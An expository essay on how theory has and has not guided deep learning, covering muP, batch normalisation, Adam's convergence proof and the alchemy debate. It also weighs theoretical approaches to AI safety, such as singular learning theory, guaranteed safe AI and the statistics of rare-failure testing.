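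With Adam, the same learning rate can change a wide layer's output much more than a narrow layer's. Suppose a unit adds up n inputs, each about 1 in size and multiplied by a weight. Before training, the weights are random, with a typical size of 1/√n, so the terms partly cancel and the total is about 1 however large n is. Training then moves the weights in directions that match the inputs, so the changes add up. Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate, however large or small the slope is, so one step can change the total by about n times the learning rate. At a rate of 0.01, this is 1.28 for 128 inputs and 82 for 8,192. Dividing the rate by 64 for the wider layer brings the change back to 1.28.

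Yang and colleagues derived such a rule for every layer. They call it the maximal update parametrisation, or muP, because it lets every layer learn as much as possible without its outputs growing without bound as the network widens. It comes from an infinite-width limit in which features still change during training, unlike the limit behind the neural tangent kernel. The table gives the rule for Adam when a developer multiplies the width of the hidden layers by m.

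| Weights | Learning rate | Variance of the starting weights |
|---|---|---|
| From the input to the first hidden layer | unchanged | unchanged |
| Between hidden layers | divided by m | divided by m |
| From the last hidden layer to the output | divided by m | divided by m² |

Practitioners usually leave all the learning rates unchanged and divide the variance of the output weights by m instead of m². Transformers, the networks behind most language models, need one further change, to the scale of the products they use to compare words.

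A developer can then tune a small model that follows the rule and copy its settings to a large one. Yang and colleagues tuned a language model with 40 million parameters and copied the settings to one with 6.7 billion. The large model beat the published results for a GPT-3 model of the same size, and the tuning used 7 per cent as much compute as the main training run. If compute is proportional to the number of parameters, that is enough for about a dozen full-length runs of the small model, or more runs if they are shorter. Yang and colleagues also copied settings from a model with 13 million parameters to BERT-large, which has 350 million, and again beat the published results. Nobody knows how well the developers of those earlier models had tuned them, so the comparison is good evidence that the copied settings work but not that they are the best possible.

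Yang and colleagues derived the rule only for changes in width. They also copied settings between models that differed in depth, batch size and length of training, but only experiments on transformers supported this. They listed weight decay among the settings that don't carry over.

Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, examined why good learning rates carry over best to wider networks when developers strengthen weight decay as well as applying muP, a puzzle that several groups had noticed. In the common form of weight decay, the program multiplies the weights at every step by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. After a while the growth caused by the updates balances the shrinking, and the size of each update relative to the weights settles at a level proportional to √(ηλ). If a network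 becomes 16 times as wide, muP divides η by 16, which makes the relative updates four times smaller, as the theory requires. Multiplying λ by 16 as well, which worked best in practice, leaves ηλ unchanged and so cancels this reduction.

Kosson and colleagues traced the puzzle to the derivation's assumption about how closely updates match the inputs. An update computed from a single example matches that example's input perfectly, but language models train on large batches, and an update that combines many examples matches each of them less well. In their measurements on LLaMA-type language models, the assumption held only briefly at the start of training. After that, wide and narrow networks needed relative updates of about the same size, which the adjusted weight decay provided. Most of muP's benefit came from keeping the early steps small. Developers already do this with warmup, starting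 with a low learning rate and raising it gradually, and a stronger warmup could largely replace muP. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) also cites research in which muP helped mainly early in training.

The rule is still a success for theory. Several developers of openly documented language models have used versions of it, and Simon and colleagues count the transfer of settings from small to large models among the practical benefits of theory so far. But the derivation explains only the first part of training. After that, the method depends on an adjustment that other people found by experiment.

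### Batch normalisation

The experiments on batch normalisation were convincing from the start, but the explanation was weak. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, proposed rescaling the signals inside a network during training. For each unit, the program takes its totals for all the examples in SGD's current batch, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. If the totals are 2, 4, 6 and 8, the results are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The program then multiplies these by one learned number and adds another, so training can undo the rescaling if that lowers the loss.

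Batch normalisation let an ImageNet network reach the same accuracy in one-fourteenth of the training steps. An ensemble of these networks had a top-5 error of 4.8 per cent, compared with AlexNet's 15.3 per cent three years earlier.

Ioffe and Szegedy thought batch normalisation worked by reducing "internal covariate shift". When training changes an early layer, the layers after it receive inputs with a different mean and spread and have to readjust. Keeping the mean and spread fixed should prevent this. Ioffe and Szegedy plotted the inputs of one unit in a small network, which were steadier with batch normalisation than without, but they didn't test whether this was why training was faster.

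Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, tested this by reintroducing the instability. They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with batch normalisation and added random noise to the signals straight after the rescaling. The mean and spread of the noise changed at every step, so each layer's inputs shifted more than in a network without batch normalisation. If the original account were right, the benefit should have disappeared, but the noisy network trained almost as well as the one with ordinary batch normalisation and much better than the one without it. The same noise stopped a network without batch normalisation from training at all.

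Because the mean and spread could be the wrong things to measure, Santurkar and colleagues also tried a definition closer to the original idea. They computed the slopes for one layer's weights, updated all the earlier layers, and computed the slopes again. A large difference means that the changes in the earlier layers have disrupted that layer's training. By this measure, networks with batch normalisation often had more internal covariate shift than networks without it. In a 25-layer network with no non-linear operations, the shift was close to zero without batch normalisation. With it, the slopes before and after the update were almost unrelated, yet the network trained better.

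"How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?" (2018) proposed that batch normalisation makes the loss smoother, so that the slope at one point remains a good guide for a longer step. With batch normalisation, the slope changed much less along the direction of each training step, by a factor of nearly 100 early in training. The paper also proved that, under mild conditions, adding batch normalisation after one layer makes the loss smoother with respect to that layer. Other ways of rescaling the signals worked about as well, even though some made the layers' inputs less stable, so the paper suggested that the success of batch normalisation might be "somewhat serendipitous".

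Some evidence soon contradicted the new explanation too. *PyHessian* (Yao, Gholami and colleagues, 2019) measured how sharply the loss curves in all directions, not only along the training steps. Removing batch normalisation made the loss more sharply curved in networks of 32 layers or more, as the smoothing account implies, but flatter at the end of training in a 20-layer network. Yao and colleagues pointed out that the theorem deals with one layer at a time and ignores interactions between layers. *Batch Normalization Explained* (Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2022) described another effect. A network that replaces negative totals with zero divides the space of inputs into regions and applies a different linear function in each. Batch normalisation moves the boundaries of these regions towards the training data, even while the weights are still random. These effects may all contribute to the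 speed-up, but none of the studies measured how much each one contributes.

The evidence against the original explanation is stronger than the evidence for any of the explanations proposed since. One well-designed experiment was enough to rule out a cause. To establish one, researchers would have to change a single factor, such as smoothness, while holding everything else fixed, and nobody has found a clean way to do that.

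In July 2025 the conference ICML gave Ioffe and Szegedy its Test of Time award for their 2015 paper on batch normalisation. The award page reprints the paper's abstract, including its explanation in terms of internal covariate shift. Ioffe was more cautious in the talk, which ICML (2025) lists as *Batch Normalization: the right, the wrong, and the unexpected*. According to *BatchNorm ten years on* (2025), a blog post by someone who watched it, Ioffe reviewed the later research for and against the various explanations. The post also reports that batch normalisation cut the training time of Google's image network from thirty days to fifteen, and then to three once the team raised the learning rate.

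### Adam

Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba introduced Adam, now the most popular way to train neural networks, in a paper for the 2015 ICLR conference. For each weight x, Adam keeps a running average m of recent slopes and another, v, of their squares. If g is the current slope, each step makes three changes:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

x ← x − αm/(√v + ε).

The user sets the learning rate α and the tiny constant ε, which prevents division by zero. The settings β₁ and β₂, often 0.9 and 0.999, control how slowly older values fade from the averages. Dividing by √v makes the steps about as large for weights with small slopes as for weights with large slopes, so the same learning rate works for all of them.

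Kingma and Ba also offered a proof that Adam's average regret per step shrinks to zero if the losses are convex. The loss function may change at every step, as it does when each step uses different examples. Regret is Adam's total loss so far minus the total loss over the same steps for the best single value of the parameters.

*On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (Reddi, Kale and Kumar, 2019; first presented in 2018) showed that this is false, using a counterexample with a single weight x between −1 and 1. The losses are straight lines whose slopes repeat in the order C, −1, −1, where C is more than 2. The slopes add up to a positive number over every three steps, so the best choice is x = −1. The moves below, in multiples of the learning rate, are for C = 3, β₁ = 0 and β₂ = 0.1, ignoring ε, once the averages have settled into a cycle. The last column shows AMSGrad, the replacement the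 paper proposed.

| Slope | √v | Adam's move | AMSGrad's move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.86 | 1.05 left | 1.05 left |
| −1 | 1.31 | 0.76 right | 0.35 right |
| −1 | 1.04 | 0.97 right | 0.35 right |
| All three steps | | 0.68 right | 0.35 left |

Ordinary gradient descent would move 3 units to the left and 2 to the right, for a net movement to the left. In Adam, the large slope is the informative one, but it also raises v, the running average of squared slopes, which shrinks the resulting step. By the time the small slopes arrive, v has fallen again and they count almost in full. Adam therefore drifts to x = +1, the worst point in the range.

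Kingma and Ba's proof had assumed that the ratio of √v to the learning rate never falls, which means that Adam's steps never grow relative to the slope. In the example, they grow every time the large slope fades from the average. AMSGrad prevents this by dividing by the square root of the largest v so far. Reddi and colleagues proved that its average regret does go to zero, and reported early experiments in which it did as well as Adam or better. But Tran and Le (2019), in *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version*, found that this proof also had a mistake, because it treated settings that vary from step to step as if they were equal. They supplied a corrected proof, so AMSGrad's theorem still holds, unlike Adam's.

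A setting of β₂ = 0.1 is far from what people use, but Reddi and colleagues also proved that a bad sequence of losses exists for every pair of settings with β₁ < √β₂, which includes the usual ones. *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (Heilman and Mohanty, July 2026) extended this result to all values of β₁ and β₂ from 0 up to but not including 1, and to related methods such as AdamW and Muon. The paper used slopes of 2 + δ, −1 and −1, where δ is a small positive number that depends on the settings, and showed that the same failure can happen when the slopes come in random order.

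The average regret in the new example is 2δ/3, so how much this matters depends on the size of δ. GPT-3's developers used β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95. With these values, and ignoring ε, Adam drifts the wrong way only if δ is below about 0.0027, so the average regret is less than 0.002. With β₂ = 0.999, as in BERT, δ has to be below about 0.00005. Adam can do worse on the older kind of example at these settings, but only if the rare slopes are many times larger than the common ones. Reddi and colleagues thought such slopes could occur in practice, and noted that a large β₂ helps.

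Adam's users had little reason to care about the theorem, because it was about convex losses and they were training neural networks. Heilman and Mohanty list BERT, GPT-3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3 among the language models trained with Adam or AdamW, and write that Adam still seems to be more widely used than AMSGrad despite its weaker guarantees. In April 2025 ICLR (2025) gave Kingma and Ba its Test of Time award. The award citation praises Adam's speed, stability and practical success, and doesn't mention the proof.

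### The alchemy dispute

When Rahimi compared deep learning to alchemy in the 2017 award talk, batch normalisation was one of the examples. The paper that had won Rahimi and Recht the award had a much closer connection between theory and method. In it they replaced each input x with D numbers of the form

√(2/D)·cos(ω·x + b),

where the program draws each ω at random from a bell curve and each b at random between 0 and 2π. A theorem from the 1930s implies that the dot product of two such lists equals the Gaussian kernel on average. The typical error is at most about 1/√D, or 0.02 for 2,000 features. For 60,000 images, the program can then train an ordinary linear classifier on 120 million numbers instead of working through the kernel SVM's billions of products. The method is quick, simple and convex, and a user can work out in advance how good the approximation will be.

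Rahimi said that alchemists had discovered useful things, including ways of working metal and making glass, but had also believed that they could turn lead into gold. Rahimi thought this state of knowledge was good enough for sharing photographs but not for systems that affect health care or public debate. Rahimi also complained that everyone repeated the phrase "internal covariate shift" when discussing batch normalisation, although hardly anyone could say what it was or why reducing it should help. Rahimi called for simple experiments and simple theorems to explain such methods, but didn't ask people to stop using them.

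In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, LeCun argued that inventions usually come before their theory because theorists prefer simple phenomena and take up a complicated one only once it has practical importance. He compared complaining about the lack of theory to criticising James Watt, who improved the steam engine, for not being Carnot, who later explained the limits of all such engines. LeCun also thought the complaint was dangerous, because the same attitude had led researchers to abandon neural networks for more than ten years in favour of methods they could prove things about. He likened this to searching for lost keys under a street light when you know you dropped them somewhere else. Among the methods people had wrongly preferred, he mentioned "1957-style random feature methods", a dig at the prize-winning paper, whose features were fixed like those of Rosenblatt's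 1957 perceptron.

LeCun's history is selective. He rightly lists radio as coming before information theory, but Maxwell's equations had predicted radio waves about twenty years before Heinrich Hertz produced them. He also lists the computer as coming before computer science, although Alan Turing described a universal computing machine in 1936, before anyone had built an electronic one. In machine learning, boosting and muP both came out of theory. His point about neural networks is stronger, since convolutional networks had beaten SVMs on digits and photographs of toys while many reviewers preferred convex methods. But Rahimi had objected to leaving methods unexplained, not to using them.

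The theoretical computer scientist Boaz Barak made a more limited reply in Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight*. Barak agreed with LeCun that a demand for theory shouldn't hold up useful algorithms, and noted that Jack Edmonds had given the same warning in the paper that defined polynomial time. But he argued that someone who wants to understand the terrain, rather than find the keys, does well to start where the light is good and work outwards. A reader commented that LeCun was attacking a strawman, because good theorists try to understand and improve the things people use. Another suggested that the people under the streetlight were those who kept improving scores on familiar tests while tiny changes to an image could still fool their networks.

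The two sides disagreed less about batch normalisation than their tone suggests. The method had worked for years without a correct explanation, which supported LeCun's side, but most people had believed an incorrect one, which supported Rahimi's. Santurkar and colleagues did more or less what Rahimi had asked for. They cited the talk and thanked both Rahimi and Recht for comments on a draft.

### Ablations and other remedies

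In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) turned the complaint into practical advice. They used batch normalisation as their example of speculation presented as explanation. Ioffe and Szegedy had never defined how to measure internal covariate shift, so nobody could check the claim that batch normalisation reduces it, but a later paper called internal covariate shift a "well-known" problem. Lipton and Steinhardt contrasted this with the paper that introduced dropout, which compares the method to sexual reproduction, but only in a section labelled as motivation.

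Lipton and Steinhardt cited the Adam paper as an example of "mathiness", the use of mathematics to impress rather than clarify. The paper was about training neural networks, whose losses are generally not convex, so it hardly needed its theorem about convex losses, and the theorem was wrong. They thought reviewers were partly to blame. Early in Lipton's doctorate, an experienced colleague had advised him to put more equations in a paper because reviewers liked them. Both men admitted to the same faults, and Steinhardt named one of his own papers, in which a theorem had little to do with the proposed algorithm.

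Lipton and Steinhardt's main experimental remedy was the ablation study, in which researchers remove one part of a method at a time and measure how much performance drops. Without it, readers can't tell which of several changes produced an improvement, or whether the improvement came from more careful tuning. They cite work by Gábor Melis and colleagues, who tuned several language models equally carefully and found that a design that had hardly changed since 1997 did better than a series of supposedly improved ones.

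Ablations can mislead if the parts of a method overlap. Suppose two changes do the same job, so that accuracy rises by two points with either one or with both. Removing just one from the full method does not lower accuracy, and a careless reader would conclude that neither is useful. An ablation's result also depends on the rest of the system. Balancing the outputs of neighbouring units had helped AlexNet, but when Karen Simonyan and Andrew Zisserman tried it in a deeper network two years later, it did not help.

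An ablation also can't test an explanation. Removing batch normalisation from a network shows that the method speeds up training, which Ioffe and Szegedy had already established. To find out why, Santurkar and colleagues had to keep the method and interfere with the supposed cause of the speedup. Breiman did the same for boosting when he increased the smallest margin, although he also unintentionally changed the depth of the trees. Experiments of this kind are harder to design than ablations, because someone first has to state the explanation precisely enough to say what would count against it.

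Lipton and Steinhardt discussed several objections to higher standards, including that a research community might progress faster by publishing quickly and carelessly, much as SGD does with its inaccurate steps. The AlexNet paper had proposed several techniques without testing each one thoroughly, and some later proved unnecessary. Lipton and Steinhardt conceded that with results so strong and experiments so expensive, waiting for more thorough tests might not have been worth it. But they said most papers aren't in that position, and the extra work often takes only a few days. They also suggested reviewers should prefer a paper with one idea that works and two that demonstrably don't to a paper that combines all three and reports the same improvement.

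Conferences and journals seem to have taken up parts of this programme. In 2019 NeurIPS introduced a checklist on which it asked authors how they had chosen their settings and how many times they had run each experiment. About three-quarters of the accepted papers that year came with code, up from about half the year before. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, a journal founded in 2022, asks reviewers to judge whether the evidence supports a paper's claims, not whether the method is new or beats the best published score. These changes make results easier to check, but a researcher can satisfy a checklist without identifying what caused an improvement.

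In 2021 Sharan Narang and colleagues at Google tested several dozen published modifications of the transformer in a single program with the same training data. Most made no meaningful difference. Most of those that helped either were small changes or made the network larger or slower to run.

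## How to judge a new theoretical framework

Researchers have drawn opposite lessons from this history, and they disagree most sharply in AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. In 2022 Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside argued in *Pragmatic AI Safety*, a series of posts, that safety researchers should copy the habits that had worked in the rest of machine learning. They thought applied mathematics was poorly suited to making progress in deep learning, and that overtheorising was a common way to fail at technical problems. They wrote that someone who wants to build a mail delivery robot and starts with differential geometry is doing it wrong.

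Hendrycks and Woodside recommended turning a vague goal into a metric and then improving the score. Their main example was computer vision, where many clever people had spent years on geometry without solving recognition. They compared new methods to tsunamis that wipe out earlier research. A safety researcher in the late 2000s could hardly have devised a technique still in use today, but could have built a lasting dataset or trained students.

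Computer vision is a weaker example than Hendrycks and Woodside suggest, because geometry failed at recognising objects but worked very well for reconstructing buildings from photographs. They also wrote that deep learning theory had not yet produced insights anyone could act on, but that same year Yang and colleagues used muP to copy settings from small models to large ones.

Morgan Rogers objected that good metrics are not enough for safety, since people also need to understand risks that the metrics miss. Rogers said that theory had shaped machine learning for decades until better-performing methods displaced it, and that this didn't show theory was useless for safety. Rogers added that safer systems might have to perform worse, just as privacy rules keep useful data out of training. Woodside replied that a usable theory would give firmer assurance than engineering, but that theory's record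 in deep learning made one unlikely.

Rogers is right that a guarantee can justify accepting a lower score, but SVMs show that the guarantee may be worth little. Someone who chose a Gaussian SVM for the cluttered toy photographs accepted a 43 per cent error rate in exchange for a proof about the training loss.

John Langford took a position between these two. In *All Models of Learning have Flaws*, he listed the strengths and weaknesses of more than a dozen frameworks. He credited convex optimisation with clean solutions that need little human attention, but warned that people were tempted to forget that the losses that matter in practice aren't convex. Kernel methods were too slow on large datasets, and the bounds of statistical learning theory were often loose or vacuous. Gradient descent was finicky and came with little theoretical guidance. Langford concluded that theories need testing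 to see whether they predict what happens.

A reader asked whether anyone had broadly tested the theories behind SVMs and boosting before publishing them at theory conferences. Langford answered that the ideas of kernels and wide margins were older than those papers, and that learning theory had affected practice far less than Newton's or Maxwell's work had in physics. In *Use of Learning Theory* he wrote that theory helped him most in its crudest forms, for example when he was deciding whether a problem called for learning at all or whether there were enough examples for a flexible method. Rahimi, in *Response to Yann LeCun*, likewise said that mathematics for its own sake wouldn't help, and that the real problem was teaching.

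### Five questions, tried on SVMs

These arguments suggest five questions to ask about a theory. The table gives rough answers for the theory of SVMs at two dates.

| Question | 1995 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Do its assumptions hold for systems in use? | Yes for training, no for the margin argument | Yes for training, and valid margin bounds existed |
| Is the guarantee about the quantity that matters? | Mostly no | Partly, since theorems linked hinge loss to errors |
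| Does it predict measurements in advance? | Roughly | Sometimes |
| Does it rank methods correctly? | Nearly | Not on large, varied image sets |
| Does it hold at larger scale? | Doubtful | No |

Asking about scale would have given the earliest warning about support vector machines. In 1995 one could already calculate that ten times as many examples would mean a hundred times as many products in the dual problem. Steinwart later gave another warning by proving that the number of support vectors grows in proportion to the size of the training set if the classes overlap.

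Ranking would have given only a weak warning in the 1990s, when a Gaussian SVM made fewer errors on digits than a plain network and slightly more than a convolutional one. By 2007 the SVM was making more than five times as many errors as the convolutional network on images of toys against cluttered backgrounds. The answer changed because researchers had built a harder test and had computers that could run it, not because anyone had found a mistake in a theorem. These questions therefore need to be asked again whenever data and hardware improve.

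Two of the questions would have misled people who applied them strictly. A referee who rejected SVMs because of the flaw in the original margin argument would have been right about the proof, but would have rejected one of the best general-purpose classifiers of the decade. Insisting on a useful guarantee about new examples would also have been a mistake, because a theory can fail to provide one and still be a good guide to design. When Burges tested the margin bound, it was about a hundred times too large, but choosing the kernel width with it gave nearly the best width for most digits.

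Prediction is a fairer test because a theory can partly pass it. For example, the proportion of support vectors was a sound upper limit on Cortes and Vapnik's test errors, but a poor guide to which of two SVMs would make fewer of them.

Anyone who writes such questions today knows that neural networks overtook SVMs, and can easily choose questions that SVMs fail. Neural networks would also have done badly in 1995, because they had no useful guarantee and nobody could yet show that they would work on a million photographs. The questions are more useful for finding the limits of a theory than for predicting which method will win.

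### Learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues expect a scientific theory of deep learning to emerge, and they call it learning mechanics. They want it to be fundamental, mathematical, predictive, comprehensive, intuitive, useful and humble. They call a theory fundamental if it starts from how networks are trained, and humble if it makes clear where it stops applying. They offer five lines of evidence that such a theory is possible.

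One is that researchers can solve some simplified networks exactly. Suppose a network without non-linear operations has to learn two separate relationships, each through its own pair of weights a and b, and the correct products ab are 4 and 1. Each pair starts with equal weights and a product of 0.001. If gradient descent takes tiny steps on half the squared error, the product u = ab changes at the rate

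2u(s − u),

where s is the correct value. The stronger relationship gets halfway to its target after about 1.0 units of time and the weaker one after about 3.5. Andrew Saxe and colleagues showed in 2014 that larger networks of this kind also learn strong patterns before weak ones, and ordinary networks often behave similarly.

The second line of evidence comes from limits such as infinite width, which led to muP. Simon and colleagues add the discretisation hypothesis, a conjecture that real networks are best understood as approximations to infinitely large ones. They say it would be refuted by a general benefit of finite size that nobody could get any other way. Few supporters of SVMs were as explicit about what would change their minds.

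Third, some simple laws describe whole networks. On a bowl-shaped loss with curvature h, each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηh. If h exceeds 2/η, each step overshoots by more than the last. In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues trained networks using all the training examples at every step and measured the sharpest curvature of the loss. The curvature rose to about 2/η, or 200 for a learning rate of 0.01, and then stayed close to that value while the loss kept falling over time. Theorists can now explain quite accurately why the curvature stops there, but not why it rises in realistic networks.

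The best-known laws of this kind are scaling laws. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that when data and training time were plentiful, a language model's loss on new text was roughly proportional to

N^(−0.076),

where N is the number of parameters. Ten times as many parameters therefore cut the loss by about 16 per cent. Similar formulas hold for the amount of data and computing. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had predicted the final loss of GPT-4 from models trained with no more than a ten-thousandth of the computing. That is a prediction made in advance and at a much larger scale, which SVM theory never managed.

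Scaling laws have also misled people, because a curve can fit very well and still be a poor guide if the experiments behind it share a flaw. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that developers with more computing power should use most of it for larger models. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues repeated the analysis with learning rates better suited to the length of each run, and concluded that model size and the amount of training data should grow at the same rate. Their model with 70 billion parameters beat one with 280 billion trained with about as much computing.

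Scaling laws so far describe measurements without explaining them, and nobody can yet calculate their exponents in advance for realistic networks and data. Simon and colleagues regard this calculation as a decisive test for any theory that tries to explain scaling.

The fourth line of evidence concerns training settings. If a developer doubles both the learning rate and the batch size (the number of examples in each step) of SGD, and halves the number of steps, training often follows nearly the same path. Theorists derived this rule by treating SGD as a continuous process with random noise, and worked out that for Adam the learning rate should grow only with the square root of the batch size.

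Different networks often learn similar things. Image generators with quite different designs can produce almost identical pictures from the same random input. Networks trained on text and networks trained on images also seem to develop more similar internal representations as they improve, although how similar they look depends on how researchers compare them.

*Quick Paper Review*, a blog post about the paper, found the case for some kind of theory stronger than the case for a useful one. It objected that learning mechanics had mostly explained facts people already knew, and that engineers who build language models had not found it useful. It accepted muP as an exception, but suggested that people could have found similar rules by experiment or with a toy model. The review also pointed out that learning mechanics doesn't try to identify the algorithm a particular network has learned, so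 nobody could use it to audit a system for dangerous behaviour.

A commenter argued that the theory's failure to extend to the largest models was informative, because it suggested that the missing part was a theory of data. The reviewer answered that the random-label experiments had already shown this in 2016 without sophisticated mathematics. That seems right about generalisation but less convincing about training, because knowing that the data matter isn't enough to set a learning rate.

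Learning mechanics does better than SVM theory on prediction and scale, at least for training loss. It is weakest at predicting what matters, because two models with the same loss can differ in honesty or in how they respond to a dangerous request. Simon and colleagues hope to help indirectly by giving a firmer basis to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to identify the mechanisms inside trained networks. They compare learning mechanics to physics, interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's behaviour to psychology. The comparison is reasonable, but it implies that much work remains between their theory and a safe system.

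### Singular learning theory

Proponents of singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, hope to apply it more directly to safety. Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, compares AI to the steam engine, which needed a science before people could prevent disasters. Hoogland wants to use the theory to understand trained models and to control what models learn.

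Its central quantity is the local learning coefficient, λ. Near a trained network's weights, the volume of the region where the loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly like ε^λ as ε shrinks. With two weights and the loss w₁² + w₂², the region is a disc of area πε, so λ is 1. If the loss is just w₁² and the second weight has no effect, the region is a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ is ½. As *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) explains, λ is half the number of parameters in a regular model, where changing the weights in any direction affects the loss, and smaller in a singular one, where some changes hardly affect it.

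The coefficient therefore measures how many parameters a solution effectively uses. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) gives the example of a linear network that learns a 100 by 100 table of numbers. If the table has rank r, meaning that it can be built from as few as r patterns, the coefficient is r(200 − r)/2. For rank 10 this is 950, compared with 5,000 for an unrestricted table. The VC dimension, by contrast, describes a whole set of classifiers, so it can't distinguish a simple solution from a complicated one within that set.

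The theory also makes a prediction about which solution wins. It assumes Bayesian learning, in which every setting of the weights receives a probability that depends on how well it fits the data. With n examples, the preferred region of weights is approximately the one with the lowest value of

n × average loss + λ ln n.

Suppose one solution has an average loss 0.01 lower than another, but its λ is higher by 5. With 1,000 examples, its advantage in fit is 10 and its complexity penalty is 35, so Bayesian learning favors the simpler solution. With 10,000 examples, the figures are 100 and 46, so it favors the more accurate one. The preference switches at about 4,200 examples. Researchers hope to explain sudden changes during training in a similar way, although SGD isn't the same as Bayesian learning.

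Calculating λ exactly is very difficult. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives only upper limits for fairly small networks, and reports that an earlier formula was sometimes far from the known values. Researchers usually estimate λ by making small random moves around the trained weights and measuring how much the loss rises. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) describes estimates for language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and for another model with 9 billion. In small models, changes in the estimate mark stages of learning. The paper says that for the large models, researchers had no independently identified mechanism to check the estimates against. They also hadn't shown that the estimates provide more information than the Fisher information, an older and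 simpler measure of how much each parameter matters.

Dmitry Vaintrob, who has worked on such measurements, doubts that they confirm the theory. In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, he accepts that the theory's main theorem is true when the number of examples grows without limit and the network stays the same. But real networks have so many parameters that the theorem might become accurate only with an impossibly large amount of data. The theorem also requires some directions in the weights to have exactly no effect, and the slightest imperfection destroys this property.

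The loss w₁² + 0.000001·w₂² shows the problem. Both weights affect the loss, so λ is 1, the same as for a regular model. But if each weight stays between −1 and 1, the second can add at most a millionth to the loss. At any tolerance well above that, the region looks like the strip with λ = ½. For someone studying this model, the measured ½ is more useful than the theorem's limit of 1.

Vaintrob gives two cases where he thinks the theory's predictions fail. The first is a network that learns addition on a clock face, where a rival theory based on very wide networks predicts the measurements correctly. The second is tables of weights like those in real networks, which contain a few strong patterns and many progressively weaker ones, with no clear gap between the patterns that matter and those that don't. He still praises the experiments, and suggests describing them in terms from thermodynamics,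 without assuming that Watanabe's limit applies.

Joar Skalse's *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023) argues that the theory doesn't explain generalisation in neural networks at all. Patrick Foré of the University of Amsterdam replied that the theory answers a different question from the one most people ask, and that a table of what people want and what the theory provides would make this clear. A similar table for SVMs in 1995 could have listed "few errors on new pictures" under what people wanted and "lowest training loss" under what SVMs provided.

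On the evidence so far, λ resembles the SVM's margin. The theorem that made it attractive may not apply to the systems people use, but λ could still be a helpful guide. A fair test would use λ to predict which of two large models will fail on a new kind of input, and compare that prediction with those from simpler measures. *Patterning* (2026) moves towards a stronger test by trying to connect training data to the structures that form inside a model, so that researchers can change the data and see whether the expected structure appears.

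### Proofs that an AI system is safe

Some researchers want to prove that an AI system won't cause harm. In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Christian Szegedy, who co-invented batch normalisation, proposed a framework they called guaranteed safe AI. Its world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, its specification defines which outcomes are acceptable, and its verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model.

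For an insulin pump, the world model would describe how a patient's blood sugar responds to insulin, food and exercise. The specification might be that the chance of dangerously low blood sugar is less than one in a million per day. A proof of this would be valuable, but it would apply only if the patient's body behaves as the model describes. If something the model leaves out, such as an illness, has a one in a thousand chance of happening each day, the proof can't rule out a daily risk of about one in a thousand.

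Researchers have already proved more limited properties. Suppose a linear classifier labels a digit 3 if its total is positive and 7 if it is negative, and it gives a handwritten 3 a total of 2. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the magnitudes of the weights add up to 50, changing every pixel by at most 0.03 can change the total by at most 1.5, so the label stays 3. This proof needs no assumption about where images come from. But it doesn't cover moving the digit one pixel to the left, which no person would care about, because that changes many pixels by far more than 0.03.

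In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues verified properties of neural networks that were designed to help aircraft avoid collisions and had 300 hidden units each. Three years later Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed that proofs about networks can fail on a real computer, because computers round numbers and the proofs assumed exact arithmetic. Nguyen, in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), concludes that formal verification is still hard to apply to modern networks, or works mainly where people can specify precisely what counts as correct.

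These proposals are more promising than the SVM guarantees in one respect, because the model of the world they depend on is explicit. Engineers can test that model by comparing its predictions with measurements before they rely on the proof. This should work best for a pump or a power grid, where the important quantities are few and familiar. It will be much harder for an assistant that talks to people, since nobody has equations for how a conversation affects someone's life, or an agreed definition of harm.

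AI models can now find difficult proofs, and proof checkers, programs that verify every step of a formal argument, can confirm them. This should make errors like the one in Adam's convergence proof much rarer. A checker would not have helped with the VC bound, which is correct but too loose to be useful. Checkers establish that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but people still have to decide whether the assumptions describe a real system and whether the conclusion is worth having. Now that proofs are easier to find, difficulty is also a worse reason to admire a theorem, and reviewers have even less excuse to reject a paper because its proofs aren't hard enough, as one paper's reviewers once did.

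### Where the comparison with SVMs breaks down

Researchers discovered the limits of SVMs by counting errors on held-out pictures. Safety researchers often can't do the same, because the failures they worry about are rare or haven't happened yet. If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, we can be 95 per cent confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. After 10,000 clean tests, the rate could still be 0.03 per cent, or 300 failures a day for a system that handles a million requests a day. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure, and this assumes that future requests resemble the tests.

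That assumption is especially doubtful for capable AI systems. Nguyen writes that alignment, which means making systems pursue the goals people intend, depends on whether they still pursue those goals in conditions unlike those of their training. Good benchmark scores can't establish that they will. A malicious user may also search for the rare request that makes a system fail, whereas nobody chose the toy photographs to make the SVM fail. D. R. Cox had made a related objection to Breiman's reliance on held-out data.

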